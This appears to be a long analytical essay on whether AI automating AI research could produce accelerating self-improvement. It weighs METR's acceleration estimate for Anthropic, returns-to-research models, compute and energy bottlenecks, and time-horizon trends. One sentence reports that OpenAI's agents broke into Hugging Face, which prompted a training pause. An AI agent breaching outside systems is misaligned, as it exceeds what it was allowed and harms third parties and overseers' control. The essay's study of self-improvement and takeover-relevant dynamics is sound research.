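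OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But when OpenAI looked at its researchers' everyday requests over the previous six months, it found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure leaves out failed tasks, includes months when the models were weaker, and doesn't distinguish between agents that needed one hint and agents that needed constant steering.

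### Research judgement

People still make most of the decisions about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Researchers call this judgement or "taste", and Anthropic has tried to measure part of it.

One test used 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

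This doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten is bad, a model with these scores would beat the researcher in about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%).

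The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so this kind of judgement has probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never developed good research taste. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. That seems right about the history, but somebody still has to choose which experiments to run. When agents can write a thousand experiments overnight and there is only enough compute to run fifty, choosing well matters more than before.

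People can also stay formally in charge while using less judgement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code reviews in 2,135 public AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Among "fleet operators", the developers with the most automated work, the rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so AI may not explain the whole gap. If reviewers approve code they haven't properly read, counting each approval as human work overstates how much people are doing.

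### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. That part shrinks from 80 days to 8, but the other 20 days remain. The project now takes 28 days, so the whole is only about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

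Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is only five times faster. If AI were a hundred times faster at its part instead of ten, the overall speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 4.8. Handing half of the human part to AI would raise it to 5.3, with AI no faster than before. This is why it matters so much whether AI acquires research judgement.

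In the formula, *p* is the share of working time that the tasks now sped up by AI took before AI arrived, but people often mistakenly use the share of code written by AI. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI makes all of that ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of less than 1.4. By the same arithmetic, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll would require AI to have taken over tasks that used to fill at least three quarters of people's working time.

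Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. In practice people do more of whatever has become cheap, such as trying ten versions of an experiment instead of two. How much this helps depends on how well extra AI work can make up for scarce human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that it makes up for it badly. As an illustration, give AI output *A* and human effort *H* equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. With that elasticity,

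output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and any further increase, however large, adds less than one percentage point. The estimate comes from software development, and research could be more flexible. Both formulas also hold the human part fixed, but Anthropic expects AI to keep taking over more of it.

### An outside estimate

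One can also measure how fast the models are improving, rather than adding up the parts. METR staff did this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, compute and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

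The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

That makes AI's contribution much smaller than the eightfold rise in code or the fourfold gain in the poll. In ordinary software, too, the increase shrank at each step from lines of code to releases. A pace of 1.7 is still a large effect, since each year would bring about twenty months of progress at the earlier rate.

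The estimate is uncertain, however. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

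Companies may also describe their own progress selectively. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that the private version called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speedup of about 1.3.

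### Fixed weights and human starters

Some critics think these metrics measure the wrong thing, because a model's weights stay fixed while it runs and people start every training run, as Riemer and Peter stress.

El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people choose the goals, the data and the design of the network. He says that experiments meant to produce self-improvement yielded modest gains, which levelled off after one or two cycles. People also came up with every major design breakthrough from 2023 to 2025.

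AI models can help improve the next generation without redesigning themselves. If a model finds a way to train networks with 10% less compute, engineers could use that method to train a more capable model, which could then find a better method for the one after that. Computer chips have improved enormously without any chip redesigning itself, and engineers have long designed new chips with software that runs on the previous generation.

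People start every training run, which shows that they have control but not how much of the work they do. If AI designed a run, wrote the code and prepared the data, a person might only spend a second starting it, but could still refuse. People can also pause training. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

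But stopping one project doesn't necessarily slow the whole company. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure systems, and one type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, measured by the computing power it used. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

El Louadi's evidence is also quickly becoming outdated. He wrote in November 2025, and as late as February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of the work that Anthropic rated. He is still right that nobody has shown sustained self-improvement without people, since by Anthropic's own ratings Claude did none of the company's AI research fully autonomously in August.

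His argument about costs is less convincing. He points out that yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. No model can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, regardless of how AI research was progressing.

The growing difficulty of finding improvements could still stop the process, even if the exam is a bad way to measure that difficulty. A model that speeds up research by 70% will help produce a better successor sooner. But if the next improvement is twice as hard to find, the model after that may take longer to arrive, and the process will slow down even though AI is doing more of the work.

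## Working out whether self-improvement would accelerate

Economists have a simple model for weighing the speed that AI adds to research against the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### Why feedback isn't enough

AI can help train better AI and still speed up progress only slightly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, found algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. If each later model cut the time by another 1%, training would be only about 11% faster after ten rounds.

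*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, stresses that a system can get better at its job without getting better at improving itself. For example, an agent that takes notes on past programming tasks may solve more tasks every week while still using the method its designers wrote for choosing what to note.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the terms "foom" and "fizzle", which come from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In a foom, a 10% improvement in AI software raises the output of AI research by more than 10%, and progress accelerates. In a fizzle, it raises the output by less than 10%, and progress slows. Good assumed a foom in his argument for an intelligence explosion but gave no reason to expect one.

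### A model with two numbers

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a fixed number of chips. Better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper in compute to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let *E* be the amount of research effort. The percentage growth rate of *S* then depends on two numbers:

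- *a* is the gain from more research effort. When *E* doubles, progress speeds up by a factor of 2ᵃ. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Most economists expect less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- *b* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When *S* doubles, progress by the same researchers slows by a factor of 2ᵇ.

With a constant *c*, this gives

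growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*ᵃ × *S*⁻ᵇ

The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of model in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. While people do the research, *E* grows only when companies hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles too. Replacing *E* with *S* gives

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

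If *a* is larger than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, the rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If *a* is smaller, the rate falls. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio *r* = *a*/*b*, called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

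Suppose the first doubling takes six months and *a* − *b* is 0.25. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or 1.19, so each one takes 0.84 times as long as the last. The doublings take 6 months, 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 3.0 and so on, and infinitely many of them would take a total of 6/(1 − 0.84), or about 38 months. If *a* − *b* is −0.25 instead, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last (6 months, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1), and the total grows without limit.

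| Improvement in software | *a* − *b* = 0.25 | *a* − *b* = 0 | *a* − *b* = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (4 doublings) | 19 months | 2 years | 32 months |
| 256 times (8 doublings) | 28 months | 4 years | 8 years |
| 4,096 times (12 doublings) | 33 months | 6 years | 18½ years |

The three columns differ little at first. The accelerating case reaches a 16-fold improvement only five months before the steady one, and even the slowing case gets there in under three years. So rapid progress just after automation would be weak evidence that *r* is above 1.

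The ratio *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. With *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.5, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, *r* is also 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long.

### Why growth stops short of infinity

The equation gives the unrealistic result of infinitely many doublings in 38 months because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain took effect as soon as it was discovered. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that real AI improves in rounds. People or AI systems must design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

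Suppose every round takes three months and each new system squares the level of the last. Starting from 10, the software reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after a year 10¹⁶. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite on every date because only finitely many rounds fit into any period.

Self-improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if its rounds shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. If the second round instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. A minimum round length would also rule out a singularity. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence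 explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Companies can shorten a round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is hard to see how they could bring it close to zero.

In Ord's analysis, an intelligence explosion would therefore normally grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity. The explosion Good described could still happen, but without a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Kurzweil also had doubts about a mathematical singularity, and Ord quotes his remark that it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

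The more practical limit is a ceiling on how good software can get. As software approaches that ceiling, *r* must fall below 1 and the curve flattens. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before software reaches it. If the ceiling is 16 times today's level, the acceleration shown in the table would be brief, but a ceiling of 4,000 times would leave room for the most abrupt change in the history of technology.

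### Estimates of *r*

One can estimate *r* by counting doublings. If research effort in some field doubled twice while the efficiency of its software doubled three times, *r* was about 1.5.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how long software in several areas of AI took to double in efficiency with the growth of research inputs, and arrived at a range from 1 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their range alongside a new estimate and several others. The others include estimates for computer vision by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and for several fields by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

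| Source | Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None listed | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models in use | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

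Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include it. Eth and Davidson's range starts at the threshold. If *a* is 1, the bottom of their range gives steady exponential growth, and at the top each doubling takes 40% less time than the one before.

The data are less reliable than the precision of these estimates implies. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for the number of researchers. For language models they counted only papers on language, although an important part of these models, the "residual connection", drew heavily on work in computer vision. They also tried using figures from OpenAI. After late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language model software became about three times as efficient each year. Weighting compute at two thirds and staff at one third gives an *r* of about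 0.96, half their estimate from papers. This method also omits relevant research, because it ignores what OpenAI learns from universities. Research effort probably grew more slowly at universities, so including it would raise *r*.

Compute also grew enormously over the same period, which is a deeper problem because some software improvements work only at large scale. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might find improvements much more slowly than the historical record implies.

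Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies looked for methods that suit ever larger models because their compute kept growing, and that they would look for different methods if their compute were fixed. This is plausible but untested, so I think the published values of *r* are more likely too high than too low for a software-only loop.

The model also leaves out part of what people fear, because it treats greater efficiency as adding more AI researchers, not cleverer ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. But Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little, so the number of copies can also overstate what AI could do.

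### Ideas need experiments

The simple model also leaves out experiments. A million AI researchers could propose a million changes to a training method overnight, but they would have to share the same chips to test them.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace computing. The elasticity of substitution, which the previous section applied to AI output and human effort, measures this. If it is above 1, researchers who lack compute can make up for it by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra thinking is worth less and less until more compute arrives. Whitfill and Wu work out what each case requires for an explosion:

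| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *a* > *b* | The same as in the simple model |
| Exactly 1 | *a* × (labour's weight in research) > *b* | Harder to meet |
| Below 1 | *b* < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |

Ho and Whitfill apply the middle case. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research and thinking for the other third, so every estimate of *r* falls to a third of its value. For language models, 1.89 becomes 0.63, and all their other estimates are also below 1. In the last case, an explosion is very unlikely. If ideas got easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

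Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case is true. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. In that time, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

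But a researcher in 2024 may have needed more compute only because models had grown. Finding out what works in a very large model may require testing it in one nearly as large. So in a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

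Better software wouldn't remove this bottleneck. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed to train the leading model. Companies can then train a better model, and testing ideas at that level takes as much compute as before.

The second result depends on one very weakly supported number. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90% went to experiments. The two sources may define research differently, but a ratio of research to training compute that could be one to three or nine to one can't support a firm conclusion. Whitfill and Wu say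 themselves that it isn't obvious which version to believe.

The disagreement depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. They sometimes do, as with scaling laws, the regular curves that let researchers forecast a large model's performance from much smaller ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But that gain happens only once. For the self-improvement loop to continue, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and there is no data on whether it would.

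### The tasks left for people

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, but Claude led only about a quarter of the work in August 2026, by Anthropic's own ratings. In Tadepalli's paper, from October, AI takes over the research gradually and never completely.

It replaces *S* with two kinds of progress: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. The simple model treats them as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli writes that, taken literally, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

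Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, and all the human researchers move to the other half. As AI gets more efficient, its half costs less and less, until nearly all of the time goes into the human half. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can then speed up by at most

(share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *σ* is 0, the limit is two, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises it to about six. If AI could do 80% of the tasks, the limit would be five in the first case and about 62 in the second.

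Efficiency gains therefore can't sustain an explosion unless AI also keeps taking over tasks. Capability gains aren't enough on their own either, because if a model learned to do every research task but didn't get cheaper to run, the company would have the same number of AI researchers spread over more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*. Both must be above 1, and the lower one determines how the loop behaves.

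For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests imply that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting *r* is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

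Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. In 49% of them, both conditions held and an explosion followed. In 37% only efficiency improved too slowly, in 7% only capability did, and in another 7% both did. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The result depends almost entirely on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that rate differ too much for any simulation to resolve the disagreement. The highest of the four estimates the paper combines would give an *r* of about 1.4. The lowest, which counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, would give about 0.1.

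The favourable result for capability is also less secure than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But deciding which of two projects should get the company's chips might take a good researcher ten minutes, and people still do that kind of task. If some of the hardest tasks are short, a longer time horizon won't automate them. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's objection.

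### What a better model would have to contribute

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is now strong enough to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though nobody adds people or chips. To find out, they follow one improvement around the loop.

1. More research produces better algorithms. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of research effort yields about one doubling of efficiency.
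2. Better algorithms produce a more capable model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points.
3. A more capable model produces more research. How much more is unknown.

The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort again, so each point must increase it by roughly 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research productivity would have had to rise by about 15% when its staff switched models.

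Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the third step from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers estimated in the staff poll. Models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when surveys hadn't yet found a clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms multiplies research effort by about 1.5, less than the doubling the loop requires. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

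This is good evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself on average over that period, since even a generous estimate of the gain is below the threshold. It is much weaker evidence about the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more, because a model that can run a whole experiment helps more than one that completes lines of code. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation also combines a poll about one model, Mythos Preview, with the test score of another, Opus 4.8.

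The 15% threshold may be rising too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than before, and algorithms aren't improving proportionally faster, each doubling of research inputs yields less than one doubling of efficiency, which would raise the threshold.

Even a real acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress will be rapid for a while, but once that stage needs almost no compute, the total has fallen by about half and can't fall much further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, as in making programs run faster, so progress might speed up a lot in mathematics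 and software but very little in messier fields.

### Tenfold in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues present the most dramatic scenario, asking what would happen after AI had taken over all of AI research. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

AI that could do AI research would supply a lot of labor. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, and the paper's margin of error is tenfold in either direction. This assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI used all those chips for research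 instead of serving customers.

The paper then applies the simple model, using the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields. This gives *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months AI progress is ten times faster than at the start. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

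An *a* of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord, Tadepalli, and Whitfill and Wu all assume *a* is at most 1. Setting *a* to 1 with the same *r* doesn't change the conclusion, but reaching ten times the pace then takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The time needed to produce each new generation of AI is a bigger problem. In the paper's example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but a large training run currently takes three months or more. The equation also reaches infinity around month 19, so by month 17 it is already close to where it must break down. A twofold or threefold increase in pace is more credible than a tenfold one because it comes earlier, while doublings still take months.

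Chan and colleagues acknowledge these uncertainties. They say that the evidence on compute is mixed, that they lack data on which tasks will resist automation, and that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Developers can replace some of that text by letting models practise on problems with checkable answers. This works well for programming but is harder in biology, where someone has to run an experiment to check the answer. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, and the evidence supports that conclusion.

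The three papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. They describe different situations, so their findings could all be true. Cunningham and colleagues find that the self-improvement loop was too weak for progress to accelerate up to 2026, while people still did much of the work. Chan and colleagues find that the loop would be strong enough after full automation if compute didn't limit it. Tadepalli finds that gradual automation might or might not lead to acceleration.

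They do differ in their assumptions about compute. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* before any correction for experiments, and discuss compute separately. Ho and Whitfill's correction puts the same estimates below 1. So the same data can support either an intelligence explosion or progress that fizzles out, depending on how much AI can learn from small experiments.

The papers aren't independent confirmation of one another either, because they rely on the same handful of estimates, and Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of Cunningham's paper. Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the existing data will add little, and call for experiments instead. For example, a company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and see which find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers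 how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Chips, power and building time

If experiments are the bottleneck, AI progress can go only about as fast as companies add compute. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That steady doubling is exponential growth, but an explosion would require each doubling to come sooner than the last.

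AI could also speed up its own improvement by designing better chips or better ways of making them. This feedback loop is much slower than the software one. A company can start using a better algorithm almost at once, but a better chip needs a production line and then a data centre to hold it. Chan and colleagues estimate that these cycles take years. To shorten them, AI would have to speed up construction and manufacturing as well as design, perhaps with robots.

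Electricity is another limit. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It expects grid-connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to limit growth. If computing capacity kept doubling every seven months for five years, it would grow about 380-fold. If electricity use only doubled, chips would have to do far more computing per unit of energy. Growth in computing capacity is more likely to slow down.

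Local opposition can also stop data centres from being built. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects worth $85 billion had fallen through in three years.

However, better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which can be used to improve AI further. Revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending. Compute can therefore grow faster than revenue while investors expect a return, but its growth could slow sharply if they change their minds.

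All these limits apply to new compute. If AI can make most of its discoveries with experiments that need little compute, a shortage of power stations in 2030 would do little to stop a software explosion, because the companies already have the chips to start one.

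## Telling accelerating progress from fast progress

If AI were speeding up its own improvement, each step forward would take less time than the one before. This should show up in the record of what models could do at each date. That record is easy to misread, because people call any steep curve "accelerating", even one that climbs at a constant pace.

### Four shapes of growth

The simplest check is how long each doubling takes. *Linear* growth adds the same amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. *Exponential* growth multiplies by the same factor every month, so every doubling takes equally long. In *faster-than-exponential* growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, as it would in an intelligence explosion. An *S-curve* looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling.

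The table shows how many months each successive doubling takes. In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The S-curve starts at 1/32 of its ceiling.

| Growth | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Exponential | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Faster than exponential | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| S-curve | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 | Never |

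Something that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold in three years. Its doubling time stays constant, so this growth is very fast but not accelerating in the sense that matters here.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known record is METR's chart of time horizons, the lengths of task, in skilled human working time, that models complete half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

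1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It estimates the rest.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

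The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can also be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are like new hires, and an employee who knew the project would often finish sooner.

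Time-horizon estimates have wide error bars, especially for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to about 12. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66. When a model passes nearly every task, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and in May METR began to warn that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

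Longer tasks would raise that limit, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

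### From seven months to four

Anthropic wrote in June that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four. As examples, it said that Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed roughly 90-minute tasks a year later, and Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that.

These examples don't show acceleration. The first rise is 22-fold and the second 8-fold, so the doubling time lengthened from 2.7 months to 4, but the middle reading is too uncertain to establish a slowdown. METR puts Sonnet 3.7 at 60 minutes, with a range from 32 to 106. At 60 minutes, the rises are 15-fold and 12-fold, which is nearly steady. At 32 minutes, they are 8-fold and 22-fold, and progress seems to accelerate sharply.

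The fuller data support Anthropic's claim better than its own examples do. METR calculated doubling times for three periods, using both its old and its new tasks:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old readings for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks accounts for some of the apparent speed-up. The new set lowered the readings for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the line between them steeper. But the doubling time gets shorter on the old tasks too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) also found that it fell, from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025.

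Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the error grow with task length and could change the doubling time.

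### One step up or a continuing climb

So progress did get faster. For an explosion, it has to keep getting faster, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A year later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests.

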